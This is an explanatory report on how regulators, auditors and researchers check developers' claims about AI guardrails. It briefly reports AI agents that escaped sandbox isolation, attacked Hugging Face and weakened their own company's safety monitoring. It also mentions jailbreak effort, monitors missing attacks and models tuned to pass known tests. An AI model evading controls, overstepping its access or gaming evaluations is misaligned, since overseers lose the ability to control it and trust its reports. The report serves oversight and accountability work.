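General deception law applies to companies of any size and to every kind of guardrail. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, Florida law treats a representation, omission or practice as deceptive if it is "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably", to the consumer's detriment. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, uses a similar test and asks whether the claim was material, meaning likely to affect people's choices.

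Suppose the homework chatbot's developer advertises that the chatbot "blocks self-harm content in every language", but the filter checks only English text. The advertisement is a representation, a reasonable parent would believe it, and a parent who paid for the product because of it has lost money. A state wouldn't have to prove that the developer meant to deceive. To obtain a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation in Florida, though, the state must show that the developer knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive.

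If the advertisement had promised only "advanced filters", the developer could argue that this was puffery, vague praise that courts expect consumers to discount. The state could instead try to argue that the advertisement misled by omission, because a parent who reads "advanced filters" next to a picture of a child photographing her homework may reasonably assume that the filters check photos.

In September 2024, Texas settled a case with Pieces Technologies over claims about its AI's performance. The company sold hospitals software that drafts summaries of patients' conditions, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. (A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.) The attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing, but agreed to explain what any such figure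 in its marketing means and how the company calculated it.

These terms suit guardrail claims well. By the 3/*n* rule, a company would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations to support a rate that low. Someone would also have to decide which hallucinations were severe. A hospital that knew the definition and the number of summaries checked could judge the claim.

#### The suits against OpenAI

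Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The state alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that ChatGPT was safe and falsely claimed that it went through adequate safety testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI evaluated its GPT-4o model in one week when the work required months, and employees were dismayed that the company treated its own written testing protocol as an afterthought. If this is true, the second allegation is easier to test than the first, because the state can compare OpenAI's conduct with the protocol, which is a much more specific standard than the word "safe".

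Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions and coaches people to harm themselves or others, while OpenAI presents it as safe. Arizona also alleges that the chatbot sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

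OpenAI responded that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect", as quoted in Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It also said that its safeguards for teenagers are designed to reduce their exposure to content such as self-harm and eating disorders. Both sides could be right, because OpenAI's reply is mostly about design and the states' allegations are about how the product behaved in particular conversations. The courts may have to decide whether an ordinary parent would take a description of the design as a promise about results.

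California sued OpenAI on 16 November, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The suit concerns guardrails on models that OpenAI was still testing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI gave the public misleading assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

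The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Whether the gap is deceptive depends on how OpenAI presented the 27. If it called them a full list, that was false, but if it presented them as examples, the state would probably have to show that the other incidents were serious enough to change a reasonable reader's view.

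OpenAI had acknowledged in an August report that its models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them. It said that the attack had not affected customer data and that it was building more isolated test environments, tightening internet access and adding monitoring. It also said it had improved safety since the summer (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

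California is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and carries a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. At that rate, 400 violations would equal the $1 million that SB 53 allows for a single violation. But a court may count violations by the number of people a statement misled, which could make the total far larger.

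#### Demands for documents

To prove that a guardrail claim was false, officials usually need the company's internal records. US developers don't have to keep a file like the one the EU requires for high-risk systems, so officials demand documents case by case. By June, a group of states was examining how effective ChatGPT's safeguards were, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*. California served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September. The state's complaint alleges that the company responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

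The FTC confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that it asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. The FTC can use the subpoenas to check whether the companies' internal test results match their public claims, though a subpoena doesn't mean that either company broke the law.

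### China's filing and test banks

China's Interim Measures of 2023 require a company to assess its generative AI service and file it with the authorities if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most public chatbots. The company typically submits a safety assessment, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out the details of the assessment and took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published a full English translation of the standard as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

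The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group has eight risks classed as violations of "socialist core values", and the second has nine kinds of discriminatory content. The other 14 risks cover commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. The company builds a keyword list and three banks of questions covering these risks, then tests its model on random samples.

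| Material | Minimum size | Updates | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 10,000 keywords, with 200 for each risk in the first group and 100 for each in the second | Weekly | None |
| Questions that may draw out harmful content | 2,000, with 50 for each of the first 17 risks and 20 for each of the rest | Monthly | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks, in one sample of 1,000 that people check and another that software checks |
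| Questions the model should refuse | 500, with 20 for each of the first 17 risks | Monthly | At least 95% refused, in a sample of 300 |
| Questions the model should answer | 500, with 20 for each listed topic | Monthly | At most 5% refused, in a sample of 300 |

The 90% pass mark is in the main text of the standard. The 95% and 5% marks, and all the sizes in the table, come from an appendix of reference methods. The "T" in the standard's number means it is recommended, not compulsory, but a company that wants its filing accepted has good reason to follow it. In its introduction, CSET also questions how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and change their models quickly.

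Suppose a company tests a new chatbot, fails, retrains the model to refuse less often, and tests it again.

| Test | Needed to pass | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers out of 1,000, checked by people | 100 or fewer | 82 | 88 |
| Harmful answers out of 1,000, checked by software | 100 or fewer | 64 | 71 |
| Refusals of 300 questions it should refuse | 285 or more | 288 | 286 |
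| Refusals of 300 questions it should answer | 15 or fewer | 18 | 12 |
| Outcome | All four | Fail | Pass |

In the first test, the chatbot refused 96% of the questions it should have refused, but it failed because it also refused 6% of the harmless ones, and missing one threshold is enough to fail. The second version passes even though it gives slightly more harmful answers. A strength of the standard is that a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything. SB 53 and the RAISE Act set no limit on refusals of harmless questions.

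#### What the pass marks measure

The 90% mark applies to raw output, which the standard defines as content directly from the model without further processing. Even if the company's keyword filter would have stopped 70 of the 82 harmful answers before users saw them, the score would still be 91.8%. The test therefore measures trained behaviour, as do most of OpenAI's published tests of Astra.

The standard covers runtime guardrails separately. Providers must use keywords, classifiers or other means to detect harmful input, publish a rule for suspending users who keep submitting it, and employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. The standard sets no maximum miss rate for any of these measures. An assessor reads the technical documents, checks that the provider has published the suspension rule, and interviews the staff. The Chinese process therefore depends on descriptions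 of runtime guardrails almost as much as the American one does.

#### Comparability and preparing for the test

With fixed pass marks, officials don't have to argue over words such as "reasonable" and "adequate", as they might under the EU's nudification ban. Every company knows how many questions to ask, what counts as a pass, and that false alarms matter. Officials can see at once when a company has asked too few questions.

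The scores are hard to compare, though, because each company writes its own questions. A score of 94% on blunt questions may be worse than 91% on questions that disguise their intent. A model can also reach the 90% mark while failing an entire category. If 50 of a bank's 2,000 questions concern terrorism or extremism, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model could give a harmful answer to every one and lose only 2.5 percentage points. It could fail three categories of that size and still pass if it did well on the rest.

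A chatbot can also pass by chance. One with a true refusal rate of 6% on harmless questions has about a 28% chance of passing a test with 300 of them. The standard doesn't limit how many samples a company may draw, and with three independent attempts, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 63%.

The bigger problem is that companies can train their models for the test. The standard suggests building a bank of risky questions, using it to improve the model and then testing again, but it doesn't require companies to keep those questions out of the final assessment. A model that has learned the right responses to 2,000 known questions may do much worse on 2,000 new ones. Monthly updates to the question bank help, but the standard doesn't specify how many questions must be new. An official could check for this problem by writing 300 new questions and comparing the model's results on the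 two sets. If a chatbot refused 97% of the company's questions and 80% of the official's, the score the company filed would mostly reflect how well it had prepared the model for its own questions.

A company that prepares for a test by training its model on a wide range of harmful requests will probably make the model safer, and American developers prepare for their own tests in the same way. But a fixed pass mark gives a company more reason to focus on the questions it expects and to stop once it has passed.

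#### Political content

Many of the harms in the standard are political. The first group of risks includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the "national image" and undermining national unity, as well as promoting terrorism, violence and pornography. An accurate answer about a protest or a famine could count as harmful if an assessor decided it damaged the country's image.

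A chatbot also can't pass the test by avoiding politics. The questions it should answer include ones on China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", and it may refuse no more than 5% of those sampled. It therefore has to discuss these subjects in a way the assessor accepts, so the test affects its answers as well as its refusals.

Readers outside China should therefore be careful with a filed score. The list also has no separate entry for help with biological weapons or for models that evade control, both of which are central to SB 53. A model could comfortably pass the Chinese test and still pose these risks, which Californian developers must report on.

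## How auditors check a description

In China, assessors check runtime guardrails mainly by reading documents and interviewing staff. Auditors go further and compare a company's description with its records. Businesses often ask for such an audit before they buy software. In the United States, the usual form is a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report. The company describes its system, and an accountant gives an opinion on whether the description is fair and whether the controls in it work. A control is any measure that helps a company keep its promises, so a guardrail can be one.

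### The nine criteria for a description

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes one set of criteria for the description and another for the controls. According to AICPA's *2018 SOC 2® Description Criteria* (2025), the company uses the first set to write its description, and the auditor evaluates the description against the same set. arc42's *SOC 2* explains that customers receive an examination report from a licensed accountant, not a certificate.

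In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on the description and on the design of the controls at a single date. A Type 2 report also covers how effectively the controls operated over a period, often six or twelve months. A Type 1 audit in March would pass a fire door even if someone wedged it open that summer.

Suppose the homework chatbot's developer orders a Type 2 audit of the chatbot's output classifier, covering July to December. The classifier withholds answers that score above 0.8, and a reviewer reads those between 0.5 and 0.8 within a day. The table applies the nine criteria to this example, whose details are invented.

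| What the description must cover | What the developer might write |
|---|---|
| Services | A homework chatbot for schools, on a website and in a phone app |
| Main commitments to customers | "We withhold instructions for making weapons and review borderline answers within a day." |
| Parts of the system | The classifier, the servers, two safety managers, four reviewers, the review procedure and the chat logs |
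| Incidents that came from a failed control or seriously broke a commitment | "From 4 to 6 October, a faulty update switched the classifier off in the phone app." |
| The criteria for controls that apply, and the controls that meet them | The classifier scores each answer before the student sees it, and only the safety managers can change the threshold |
| Controls that customers must run | Each school must name someone to receive alerts about its pupils |
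| Outside suppliers | The company that supplies the language model |
| Criteria that don't apply, with reasons | None |
| Significant changes during the period | "On 20 August we replaced version 3.1 of the classifier with version 3.2." |

Plante Moran's *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019) points out that the 2018 criteria introduced requirements to disclose both commitments and incidents. Vague commitments make a clean report easier to get, because fewer incidents count as breaking them. Suppose a student gets instructions for a pipe bomb because the classifier scored them 0.3, too low to block. The classifier ran as designed, so no control failed in the ordinary sense. The developer might still have to disclose the incident as a broken commitment if it had promised to withhold such instructions, but probably not if it had promised only "advanced filters".

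The developer can also leave its suppliers' controls out of the audit, which auditors call a carve-out. A school that wants to know about the model's trained refusals would then need a separate report from the company that made the model.

### What the auditor would sample

The auditor tests operating effectiveness by picking entries from the company's records and looking for exceptions, which are cases where a control did not work as described.

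| Claim in the description | Records to sample | Example of an exception |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier scores every answer before display | 40 answers from the chat logs, with the times of scoring and display | An answer with no score |
| Only two managers can change the threshold | The list of people with access, and the log of changes | An engineer who changed teams in May but still has access |
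| Reviewers read borderline answers within a day | 40 entries from the review queue, some from weekends | An answer that waited from Friday to Tuesday |
| Every new version passes a test before release | The signed test results for each release | A test dated two days after the release |
| Staff fix confirmed failures within ten days | Tickets for reported failures | A ticket that someone closed without changing anything |

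The auditor must first check that the records are complete. For the chat logs, the auditor could compare the number of logged answers with the number on the model supplier's invoices. Otherwise the developer could leave out the three days in October, and every sample would look fine.

Even if all 40 sampled answers have a score, up to about 7% of all answers could still lack one, by the 3/*n* rule. Auditors often accept an even smaller sample for automated controls, sometimes a single case, because software should do the same thing every time. This makes sense for the rule "withhold anything above 0.8", but much less for the score itself, because a classifier may recognise one request for a bomb recipe and miss a rewording of it.

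The records in the table would not show the classifier's miss rate. If the classifier gave every bomb recipe a score of 0.3, the logs would still contain a score for each answer, and the auditor might find no exceptions. The developer could bring the miss rate into the audit by committing to a figure, such as "in our monthly test, the classifier misses no more than 5% of harmful requests". The auditor would then inspect six months of test results and perhaps rerun one of the tests. But the test would still be the developer's own, and an accountant may not be able to tell whether its prompts are too easy.

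The audit might not cover the classifier. The criteria for controls cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but only security is compulsory, according to Sikich's *How TSC (Trust Services Criteria) Can Improve Your Business*. The security criteria are mostly about keeping intruders out. A content filter fits better under processing integrity, which concerns whether a system achieves its purpose. A developer that chose only security could truthfully advertise a clean SOC 2 report that contained no test of its filter. A school should therefore check which criteria the audit covered before it reads the auditor's opinion.

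According to the audit firm Linford & Co, auditors often draft the description they will judge, and the client then reviews it. This helps small companies that have never written one, and the draft probably covers all nine criteria. But auditors are unlikely to object to vague wording they wrote themselves, such as "reviewers read borderline answers promptly", where "promptly" is too vague to test.

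The criteria were written for ordinary software suppliers, and a 2022 revision changed only the guidance on applying them (EY, 2022). AICPA has now proposed changes to both the criteria for controls and the criteria for descriptions. Comments on the draft criteria for controls close on 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026). The proposal on descriptions followed in November (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026).

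### Certifying the company's management

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews. Unlike SOC 2, it leads to a certificate, which normally lasts three years with yearly checks. Certifiers need accreditation. The American accreditation body ANAB granted its first accreditation for this standard in September 2024, according to the audit firm Sensiba, which received its own in May 2025.

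A certifier auditing the homework chatbot's developer would look for evidence that the company had assessed the risk of the classifier failing, made someone responsible for that risk and acted on what it learned. The certifier would not need to find out how often the classifier fails. If the developer measured a miss rate of 20%, recorded why it accepted that rate and reviewed the decision every year, it could keep its certificate.

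The certificate still has some value, because a company that measures its miss rate every month is more likely to notice when the rate rises. But parents who see the certificate on the chatbot's website learn only how the company is run. A Type 2 report would at least give the school a list of the auditor's tests and any exceptions found.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to pay for a yearly audit by an independent firm. The auditor checks whether the platform has met its duties under the Act, including its risk assessments. If the opinion is not fully positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the platform has a month to report what it has done about them or why it disagrees.

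Apple's App Store is one of these platforms. In its first risk report, Apple (2023) identified the store's systemic risks, described its measures against them, and argued that these were reasonable, proportionate and effective. The effectiveness of app review, for example, depends on results such as the share of harmful apps that reviewers catch. The most direct test would be to submit fifty chatbots with broken filters and count how many got into the store. An auditor who only confirmed that reviewers followed Apple's procedure would have checked its operation, but would not know how many harmful apps it misses.

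Apple's *Independent Audit on the App Store* (2025) covers the year to 31 May 2025. The accountants gave "reasonable assurance", which in accounting means a high but not absolute level of confidence, and recorded nothing that they had been unable to audit. The audit does not cover Apple's third risk report, *App Store* (2025), which is dated 27 August 2025, nearly three months after the audited year ended. Apple published the two documents together in November, so a reader could easily mistake the audit for approval of the new risk report.

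The clearest result of an Apple audit concerns a much simpler check, on the verified contact details that developers must give to sell apps in the EU as a business. After its first audit, Apple (2024) reported that it had adopted the auditor's recommended process on 29 May 2024. Each week it would remove the apps of developers who still hadn't complied 14 days after Apple told them that their details had failed its check. From 25 February 2025, a technical block would stop businesses from publishing an app without validated details. This recommendation was easy to act on because a developer's details are either validated or not, whereas no comparable yes-or-no test exists for whether a chatbot's filter is good enough to pass app review.

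Officials don't treat the audit as conclusive. In 2025 the European Commission asked Apple how it finds fraudulent content, reduces financial scams in apps and protects minors, according to MacRumors' *Apple Calls Out EU for Contradictory App Store Rules* (2025).

An audit can also miss whatever the company left out of its own account. The audit report that Google (2025) published for Google Play opens with management's statement on compliance, followed by the accountants' opinion, much as in a SOC 2 report. This order makes it natural for the auditor to start from the company's claims. But X's first three risk reports did not mention Grok, so an auditor who tested only the claims in them would have tested nothing about the chatbot. To notice such an omission, someone has to compare the description with the product.

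### Safety cases

Auditors mostly check whether a company did what it said it would do in writing. In a safety case, the company also has to argue that doing so makes the system safe enough. Engineers in fields such as defence have long used safety cases.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. A developer might argue that its model isn't capable of causing serious harm. If the model becomes capable of it, the argument has to rest on the safeguards.

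The example by Clymer and colleagues is of the second kind. Its main claim is that an imaginary AI assistant, with its safeguards in place, does not raise the risk of a large-scale harm above a set threshold. The argument for this has three steps:

1. A red team tries to get past the safeguards, and the developer records how much effort this takes.
2. The developer uses that figure to estimate how many real attackers would give up, and so how much risk remains.
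3. The developer keeps measuring after launch, and fixes any new weakness before the risk rises above the threshold.

The evidence for the first step is the red team's results, which an auditor could check against the team's timesheets and transcripts. The third step depends on how fast the developer can react. Clymer and colleagues allow one month but call this an arbitrary placeholder for the developer's own cautious estimate. A real developer could support its estimate with records of past repairs.

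The second step is the most open to doubt, because there is hardly any evidence on how long would-be attackers persist. Suppose the red team needs 50 hours, 200 people a year want to misuse the assistant, and the share still trying falls exponentially with time. If people persist for 10 hours on average, about one of the 200 will last 50 hours. If the average is 25 hours, about 27 will, and if it is 100 hours, about 121 will. The same red-team result could mean very different levels of risk, and further red-teaming would not settle which is right.

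A safety case makes this premise visible, so a reviewer can accept the 50 hours and dispute the rest. But its careful structure may make a guess look better supported than it is. A reviewer could ask the developer to repeat the calculation with a much more persistent attacker and show whether the risk stays below the threshold.

### The White House accord

Outside checks on the largest AI companies vary a lot in depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit can support, with AAL-1 as the baseline and AAL-2 as the near-term goal. It also calls for auditing the whole organisation, because tests of one model may not reveal, for example, that a sales team can switch off the model's filter.

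In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI promised to bring in outside auditors when their executives and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that oversees the other three. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

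Under the accord, auditors assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A badly designed filter could meet that standard. For example, a filter that checks only English could pass if its designers intended that limit.

The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with officials on 3 December. They are to hire an auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, so an auditor hired on time may have no minimum standards to audit against for the first month. The companies also aim to have a board committee review compliance by 31 January, but Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The committees may therefore meet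 before they have any findings to discuss.

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House's statement, which describes the auditor's job as "to monitor model safety". Monitoring could be different from auditing. A firm that monitors a company's models every day becomes one of the company's controls, and someone else would then have to check the firm's work.

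Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a firm that helped design its controls, another could hire a strict auditor with no ties to it, and both would have kept the promise. Desai's firm sells audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points out. By comparison, Article 37 of the Digital Services Act bars auditors who have recently sold the platform other services related to the audit, and limits how many years in a row one firm can do the job.

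### Scope, access and later changes

Since the client usually chooses the scope, it can leave out the weakest part of its product. An audit of OpenAI's misalignment monitor limited to ChatGPT could find that the monitor worked perfectly, and a business using Chat Completions, which the monitor doesn't cover, might be wrongly reassured. Desai wants reports to state their scope, limitations and material findings clearly. That would help a careful reader, but it wouldn't stop a client from choosing a narrow scope. A standard listing the products and guardrails every audit must cover would do more to prevent that.

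Auditors also need access to material that outsiders can't see. For example, an auditor who could read Fable 5's configuration would have been much more likely than an outside tester to find the safeguard meant to quietly worsen some of its answers. Companies could limit the risk of leaks by letting auditors inspect such material on company computers without taking copies. If a company refuses access, the audit report should state what the auditor asked for and didn't get, as Article 37 requires when an auditor cannot check something.

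Even a thorough audit can be out of date by the time it is published. A Type 2 report covering Anthropic's guardrails for the six months to 30 June could have reached customers in August, after the company had loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards.

More frequent testing is one remedy. In October, AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced a joint certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines a SOC 2 audit with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that includes quarterly technical tests. Quarterly tests could still have missed the change to Fable 5 for weeks. It would be better if companies also had to tell the auditor whenever they changed a model, classifier or threshold, so that the auditor could decide whether to test again. The auditor could also run a private set of prompts every night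 to catch changes that nobody reported.

AIUC accredits the auditors who use its AIUC-1 standard, whereas separate accreditation bodies oversee ISO certifiers. A customer may reasonably ask who would discipline an AIUC-1 auditor for careless work.

Conflicts of interest over payment are harder to deal with. A company that hires and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one, and an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, argues that rules would also protect audit firms that do the work properly from being undercut by those that don't. *Frontier AI Auditing* discusses alternatives to having the audited company pay its auditor directly, such as a common fund that companies pay into and a public body uses to assign each of them an auditor. The six companies in the accord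 can choose their own auditors.

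## Whether described guardrails predict behaviour

Most people who choose a chatbot never see an audit report. A parent comparing two homework chatbots may have only the developers' descriptions to go on.

A description could help that parent in two ways. It might be accurate, so that a filter described as stopping bomb recipes in Spanish does stop them. Its quality might also indicate the product's quality, if developers who write specific, complete descriptions also tend to build better filters. One can be true without the other, since a poor filter can have an accurate description.

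### Reasons to trust a description, and reasons not to

Writing a description can improve the product, because the writer has to find out what the product does. A developer who has to list the languages a filter covers may discover that nobody tested it in Spanish.

Having to describe their safeguards in writing may have prompted some makers of companion chatbots to act. In October 2025 eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, ordered four of them to explain how they had protected children over the previous three months. According to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, none of the four had robust age checks, and two of them, Nomi and Chub AI, had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation. Chai then began redirecting some harmful prompts in real time. eSafety later reported that Character.AI had introduced age checks and removed chat for under-18s, and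 that Chub AI had withdrawn from Australia. eSafety has legal powers, however, so fear of enforcement may have prompted these changes more than the writing did.

The findings rest on the companies' own answers. But a company has little reason to invent a gap in its safeguards, so descriptions are probably most reliable where the company admits that something is missing.

Legal liability should also make claims more accurate. A developer that could face a lawsuit like the ones several US states brought against OpenAI in 2026 has good reason to check a claim before publishing it. But like SB 53, liability encourages vagueness, so it probably makes specific claims more reliable but rarer.

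Detailed descriptions may also go with better guardrails because careful companies write more. A developer that employs testers can publish its filter's miss rates, and has someone to notice when they rise. In that case the description doesn't improve the filter, but a parent can still use it as a clue to how well the filter works. The clue would be weaker if a law or an app store made every developer fill in the same form, because careless developers would then write as much as careful ones.

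On the other hand, a developer can write "we block self-harm content in every language" in a minute, while building a filter that does so takes months. Developers can also write whatever satisfies a checklist. OpenAI requires custom chatbots that use outside services to link to a privacy policy, but it doesn't review the policies. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025) checked the links for 109 outside domains and could open a policy for 92. One of the broken links was a placeholder address at example.com, evidently copied from a template.

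*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) calls this symbolic compliance and argues that large amounts of irrelevant and incorrect documentation can be worse than none. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (2026) suggests tying each statement to a recorded event, which makes outdated statements easier to spot. The homework chatbot's developer could link the miss rate to the dated test that produced it.

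Products also change. Even a description that somebody has verified can be wrong within weeks, as happened when Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards.

### Five kinds of mismatch

A developer's description can fail a test even if the developer wrote it honestly. Suppose the homework chatbot's developer writes in March that its filter stops 95% of requests for self-harm methods, and a tester finds in June that it stops 60%. The difference has at least five possible explanations.

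| Kind of mismatch | What might have happened | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scope | The 95% is for English, and the tester wrote in Welsh | A list of the languages and harms covered |
| Wrong product version | The 95% is for the school edition, and the tester used the free app | The edition and version number, from both sides |
| Out of date | The developer relaxed the threshold in May | A dated log of changes |
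| Badly measured | The developer tried only blunt requests | The developer's prompts, or a new test by somebody else |
| False | The developer's own test gave 60% | The internal test results |

A guardrail's strength can depend greatly on the type of request. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak on a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes on other harmful ones. "Experts needed five hours to break our safeguards" would be true of that model, but most readers would misunderstand it because it leaves out which requests the figure applies to.

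Companies often respond to a bad result by saying that the test used an older version. When Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates technology for families, criticised how chatbots handle teenagers' mental health, Meta replied that the test took place before it "introduced important updates" (Education Week, 2025). Even if that is true, readers can't tell whether the updates fixed the problem until somebody repeats the test.

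A description can also go out of date without the developer deciding to change the guardrails. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its agents had twice taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

Published defences have often looked much better in their first tests than in harder ones. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) describes a recent case in which a monitor's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 23%.

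Outsiders can rarely prove that a claim was false when the developer made it, because they see only the 60% and would need the developer's records to rule out the other four explanations.

### App privacy labels

The best evidence on whether developers describe their own products accurately comes from app privacy labels rather than descriptions of guardrails. Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to list the data an app collects and what it uses the data for. Apple states that it has not verified these labels, but researchers can check them by running an app and recording what it sends over the internet.

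Xiao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Lalaine*, compared the privacy labels of 5,102 iPhone apps with how the apps handled data. Their software operated each app for three minutes, captured its traffic and worked out what the data was for. The labels of 3,423 apps, or 67%, were wrong in at least one way. The software found 3,281 apps that collected some data without declaring it, 1,628 that gave the wrong purpose, and 677 that gave only some of the purposes.

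The 67% describes only the apps that Xiao and colleagues ran, not the whole App Store. They had collected 366,685 apps, too many to run, so they concentrated on those that used sensitive functions or whose labels disagreed with their privacy policies, which probably raised the rate. The software also missed many mismatches, which lowered it. When four students tested 81 apps by hand, they found mismatches in 64. The software caught only about 60% of the individual mismatches the students found, and roughly one in ten of its reports was wrong.

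Many of the errors came from other companies' code. Developers often build in ready-made components for advertising, analytics or notifications, and Apple holds them responsible for declaring what data these components collect. Xiao and colleagues found 18 component makers that published guides to filling in the label. Of these guides, 14 were wrong, incomplete or vague, so a developer could follow one carefully and still publish a false label. Of 908 apps that contained Facebook's component, 694 did not declare the data it collected.

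Some of the errors look less innocent. For 347 apps, developers stated on the label that the data was for making the app work, but the app used it for advertising. Users object less to that stated purpose than to advertising, so the error benefits the developer, although some developers may honestly see advertising as part of how the app works.

Later studies found similar problems. *AVP-Inspect* (2026), which tested apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset, counted 1,785 violations. In 63% the label omitted the data, and in 37% it listed the data as not collected. Developers' own code was much less likely to contradict their labels than components from other companies were. On Android, *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites a study of nearly 5,000 apps in which 81% misrepresented their data practices, and another of more than 100,000 apps in which 60% had different descriptions of their data practices in Apple's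 and Google's stores.

*Disclosure Divergence* (2026) notes that Android developers also over-report, declaring data that their apps don't collect. This is good evidence of confusion, because developers gain nothing by over-reporting. In interviews, developers filling in Apple's labels misunderstood the terms and were unsure what to declare.

#### How far the comparison holds

The homework chatbot's developer is in much the same position as these app developers. It describes its own product to a store that mostly doesn't check, and it depends on a language model it didn't make. If the model's maker says the model refuses self-harm requests in every language, the developer may copy that claim into its own description in good faith.

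A privacy label is much easier to check than a description of a guardrail. If the label says that an app doesn't collect your location, a single message from the app containing your coordinates proves it wrong. Disproving a claimed 4% miss rate may take hundreds of prompts, because one harmful answer is consistent with it. Many people also try to get round filters, whereas outsiders rarely try to make an app send more data than its label lists. Finally, an app developer who leaves collected data off a label breaks Apple's rules, but a chatbot developer who forgets to mention a working filter misleads parents only into being too cautious.

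So the 67% figure can't be applied to guardrails. But unchecked descriptions of guardrails are probably often wrong too, and many of the people who write them probably don't know it.

The remedies for inaccurate privacy labels may also work for guardrail descriptions. *Matcha* (2024) introduces a tool that examines an Android app's code while the developer fills in the label and points out data that the code collects or shares. A similar tool for guardrails could fill in the list of languages from the test results and leave out Spanish until somebody had tested the guardrail in Spanish.

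### Custom chatbots and store policy

OpenAI's GPT Store offers custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that anyone can set up by writing instructions and adding files. Descriptions in the store have also been poor on privacy. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) examined 4,592 connections between custom GPTs and outside services and found that only 5.8% clearly disclosed the data they collected.

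OpenAI's usage policies forbid GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship, and OpenAI reviews every custom GPT before it appears in the store. A visitor might therefore expect the GPTs in the store to follow the policies.

Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues tested this in *Towards Safer Chatbots* (2025) on 782 custom GPTs, which they found by searching for words such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework". They sent each one five direct requests for something the policies forbid. An AI model judged the answers; it had agreed with a human on 39 of 40 sample answers. A custom GPT failed if any of its five answers broke the policy, and 459 (58.7%) failed.

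| Area | Share that broke the policy at least once |
|---|---|
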